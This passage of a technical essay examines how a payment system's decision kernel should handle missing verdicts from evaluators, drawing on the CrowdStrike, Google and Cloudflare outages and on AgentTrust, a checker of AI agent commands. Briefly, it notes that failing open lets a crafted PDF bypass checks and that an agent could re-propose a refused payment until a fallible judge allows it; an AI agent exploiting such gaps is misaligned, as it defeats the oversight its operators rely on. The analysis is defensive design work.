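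A separate process with a cap on processor time would probably have kept traffic flowing. The guard that had been part of the firewall itself might have done so too. Either way, the firewall would have returned no verdict on requests that triggered the runaway match. That would have been harmless here, because the new rule was on trial and couldn't block anything. But if the sanctions lookup hung in the same way, the decision kernel would still have to decide what to do with the payment.

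### CrowdStrike's content update, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a product that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules as a data file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for these rules listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The program that validated rules before release did not catch the error because it was also written for 21 inputs.

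Falcon starts early when a computer boots, to catch malware that also starts early. Affected computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online ten days later. CrowdStrike added the missing length check, corrected the number of inputs, began releasing rules in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

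This outage is the best argument of the four for a process boundary. If the faulty code had run in an ordinary process, the bad read would have ended that process and left Windows running. A WebAssembly sandbox would also have protected Windows. But either way, Falcon would have crashed again at the next event of the same kind, leaving the computer without its verdicts until CrowdStrike replaced the file. Most owners would presumably prefer a computer that is less protected for a few hours to one that won't start. A company might choose differently if the missing verdict came from its sanctions lookup.

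### Google's Service Control, June 2025

Google's Service Control is a separate service that checks whether each request to Google's cloud interfaces is authorised and within its quota. This separation helped very little when Service Control failed. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report of how it failed.

On 29 May 2025 Google began releasing new quota-checking code for Service Control, one region at a time. No policy used the new code yet, so the gradual release didn't reveal its bug. On 12 June a new policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing as it restarted.

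Google's interfaces returned errors to customers. BTW Media reports that computing resources already in use largely kept running, but customers struggled to inspect, change or recover them. Ventrata, a Google customer, warned that some checkout and payment transactions might not complete.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the new code everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Some products took longer. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status feed, lists a total duration of 7 hours and 27 minutes.

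Customers of the programs behind Service Control could lose access even while those programs kept running, because requests couldn't proceed without an answer from it. A boundary inside Service Control, between the new quota check and the other checks, would have been more useful. Google has promised to build one and to let requests through when a check fails. Letting them through is easy to justify for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour uses up only some of Google's capacity. It would be much harder to justify for authorization, and Google didn't distinguish between the two in its pledge.

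### Cloudflare's bot-management file, November 2025

Cloudflare also scores web requests for signs that a program, not a person, sent them. The scoring module reads a file of *features*, the traits its machine-learning model uses, and Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate features. The module normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the module's limit of 200.

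Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy. The newer one, written in Rust, had no code to handle a file that was too large, so it stopped with an error and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many people.

At first the database sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network recovered and then failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. After about three hours they stopped producing the file, distributed an old one and restarted the proxy. The remaining services recovered over the next two and a half hours.

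Rust prevents the kind of bad read that crashed Windows, but it didn't keep the proxy running. A process boundary could have kept it running if the proxy had also had a rule for a missing score. With such a rule, Cloudflare could have avoided most of the outage without moving the module. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two places for the rule: the module could have fallen back on safe default settings when it couldn't read the file, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed.

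The older proxy's behaviour would be more dangerous in a payment system, because zero looks like a real score. If a score of zero meant "no sign of fraud", a failure that produced zeros would clear every payment and leave nothing unusual in the log. An evaluator therefore needs a separate way to report that it has no answer.

All four outages began when new rules or data reached machines everywhere almost at once. A payment system receives similar updates, such as new sanctions lists, spending limits and fraud classifier weights. The company can try each update on one copy of an evaluator before sending it to the rest, wherever the evaluators run.

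### Security products and the Windows kernel

After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began trying to get other companies' security products out of the Windows kernel. It met the main vendors in September 2024.

CrowdStrike had already argued for keeping security drivers in the Windows kernel, where they can observe new processes and file changes across the whole system, block malware before it reaches the disk and start before the malware does. It said it would move functions out of the kernel as Windows allowed, but that "significant work remains" before a strong product could do without a driver. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warned that reduced access could weaken protection. According to a press report carried by TechYes, partners and regulators also pressed Microsoft not to make the change alone. Microsoft sells security software itself,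 so competitors had reason to worry about who would control the new interface.

Microsoft responded by designing the interface with dozens of vendors, and CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* quotes its assurance that the process had to be "equal and transparent". In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview for partners, including CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET and SentinelOne (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft also required vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. This addresses how CrowdStrike's faulty file spread, whether or not a product stays in the kernel.

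Petri's *Windows 11 25H2* reported strong support from vendors and said Microsoft was aiming for the Windows release of late 2025. General availability came a year later, on 17 November 2026. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that a security product can now run as an ordinary program. Windows notifies it of activity involving files, processes, the registry and certain internal objects. The product applies its own rules and can, in supported cases, request that Windows block the activity. Windows can also recover if a product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

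This closely resembles a decision kernel with isolated evaluators, because a small number of trusted components supply the information and enforce the answer. It shows that vendors can sometimes get the information and control they need without sharing a runtime, provided the platform's owner builds a good enough interface. Microsoft took more than two years to build this one. Eight vendors have a schedule for adopting it, but they won't all drop their drivers immediately, so it is too early to know whether their products will protect computers as well from outside the Windows kernel.

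IlSoftware.it also points out that a security program outside the kernel can still hang, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules. If it hangs while Windows is waiting for its permission to open a file, Windows has to either open the file without it or keep the user waiting.

### Refuse, allow or ask a person

Suppose a decision kernel handles 100 payments a second and the invoice parser takes 5 seconds to restart after a crash. In a shared process without containment, the crash also stops the kernel, and 500 payments get no decision. With a process boundary, the kernel keeps running, but the same 500 payments lack a verdict from the parser. If that verdict is required and there is only one parser, the kernel has to refuse them all. The advantage of the boundary is that the kernel can try something else, such as sending the invoices to a second copy of the parser.

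If no copy answers, the kernel has to put something in place of the missing verdict. The choices are

- deny, to *fail closed* and refuse the payment
- review, to *escalate* and send it to a person
- allow, to *fail open* and decide without this evaluator

The kernel then combines the verdicts as usual. Failing open has the same effect as removing the evaluator for that payment, so an attacker who can crash the parser with a crafted PDF can bypass the evaluator at will.

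*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a Python program that checks an agent's commands with rules and, optionally, a language-model judge. If any part of the program fails, it must escalate by returning a verdict of "review" with a confidence of at most 0.3. Yang says 13 tests enforce this, but by Yang's own breakdown only five concern failures. Three of those cover the judge's fallback, mainly when an access key is missing, and two cover errors in the rule-checking code. The other eight check that harmless commands pass and that rules written for a benchmark stay out of normal use.

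AgentTrust runs in the same trust boundary as the agent runtime and catches errors as Python exceptions. It therefore can't catch a native-code crash that ends the process before Python raises an exception, or a pattern match that never finishes. AgentTrust relies heavily on regular expressions, and Python's standard regex engine backtracks much as Cloudflare's did in 2019. To turn such failures into a review, something outside the process has to detect the missing answer and respond, as the host does in Kondoju's External Verifier Contract when an evaluator exceeds the time limit.

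AgentTrust also allows any command that matches no rule and no risk pattern, unless the operator changes the default. This is reasonable for a developer's tool, which would otherwise interrupt people constantly. But if a typo keeps a rule from matching, AgentTrust registers no failure and allows the command the rule was meant to catch. Microsoft's toolkit similarly allows every action when nobody has loaded a policy.

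In 2026 Cloudflare reported that its systems now keep using the last good configuration if they can't read a new one, which it calls *fail stale*. If no old configuration is available, each system fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot management because its customers mostly want their sites to stay up, and a site can tolerate some bots for an hour.

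Failing closed can also lead people to bypass the check. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around Cloudflare, including who had approved their emergency routing changes and whether those changes had become permanent. If a finance department can't pay urgent invoices through the agent, somebody may log in to the bank directly and skip all five evaluators. An emergency route set up in advance is safer if it has a low payment limit, requires two people's approval and keeps a full record.

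The emergency route must not depend on the component that failed, as Cloudflare's login service did in 2019, and it needs regular testing. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers turned off some test rules with an emergency switch they had never used on that type of rule. This triggered an old bug, and sites carrying 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

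### One missing answer in a thousand

Even rare failures add up over a long task. As an illustration, suppose that each of the five payment evaluators fails to answer 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and that the kernel fails closed. The share of legitimate requests it wrongly refuses is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

An agent that makes 200 tool calls in one task needs 1,000 verdicts. The chance that it meets at least one such refusal is

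1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table shows how this figure changes under different arrangements. Each row changes only what it names.

| Arrangement | Tasks with at least one wrong refusal | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All five verdicts required, no retry | 63% | Nothing in safety |
| One retry, if the second attempt fails independently | 0.1% | Some time |
| One retry, if a tenth of failures persist | 10% | Some time |
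| Fraud classifier and judge optional | 45% | At least one of their verdicts on 0.2% of calls |
| Old sanctions verdict available for nine in ten failed lookups | 56% | Recent additions to the list |

A retry is the simplest remedy for a lost message or a brief overload. It doesn't help with a bad file, because the evaluator will fail on it again, as Service Control did. It can also make an overload worse if every kernel retries at the same moment. Engineers prevent this with *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program roughly doubles its wait before each new attempt and adds a random amount. Service Control lacked this, which is why one region took so long to recover.

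Retries cost little in safety as long as the kernel retries only when it has received no answer. Suppose it also retried after a deny, and the language-model judge wrongly allows a certain harmful payment 5% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one allow in three attempts is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The agent could achieve the same thing by proposing the payment again, so the kernel should remember which requests it has refused.

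Making evaluators optional reduces wrong refusals only in proportion to how many become optional. It also gives up more than the 0.2% in the table suggests, because failures may be most common on the unusual invoices that most need checking. The company could limit the risk by making the judge optional only for payments under 100 euros to suppliers it has paid before. The sanctions lookup should stay required if the law forbids the payment.

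Stored verdicts work only when the question is the same. A verdict on a supplier's name can be reused for the next payment to that supplier, but the parser's verdict on one invoice can't be reused for another. AgentTrust stores its judge's verdicts to save money, not to handle failures, but its method is a good model. It reuses a full verdict only if the action and its whole context are identical, and stored verdicts expire. For the sanctions lookup, storing the last valid list is better than storing the last verdict, because the lookup can then check new suppliers too. Either way, the kernel should set a maximum age, perhaps a day, and refuse the payment if the stored verdict or list is older.

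Escalating every missing verdict to a person would turn each refusal into a delay, but it wouldn't reduce the 63%. If the company runs 1,000 such tasks a day, reviewers would receive about 1,000 requests, which is 50 hours of work a day at three minutes each. When a sanctions verdict is missing, the reviewer would also have to search the sanctions list by hand.

Evaluator failures also tend to happen at the same time. A failure rate of 0.1% amounts to nearly nine hours a year. If all five evaluators were down during the same nine hours, the outage would cause no refusals for most tasks but would completely stop those running at the time. With 1,000 tasks spread over an eight-hour day, a 40-minute outage would send almost 17,000 requests to the reviewers. They couldn't examine that many properly, so the kernel should limit how many it escalates and refuse the rest until the evaluators recover.
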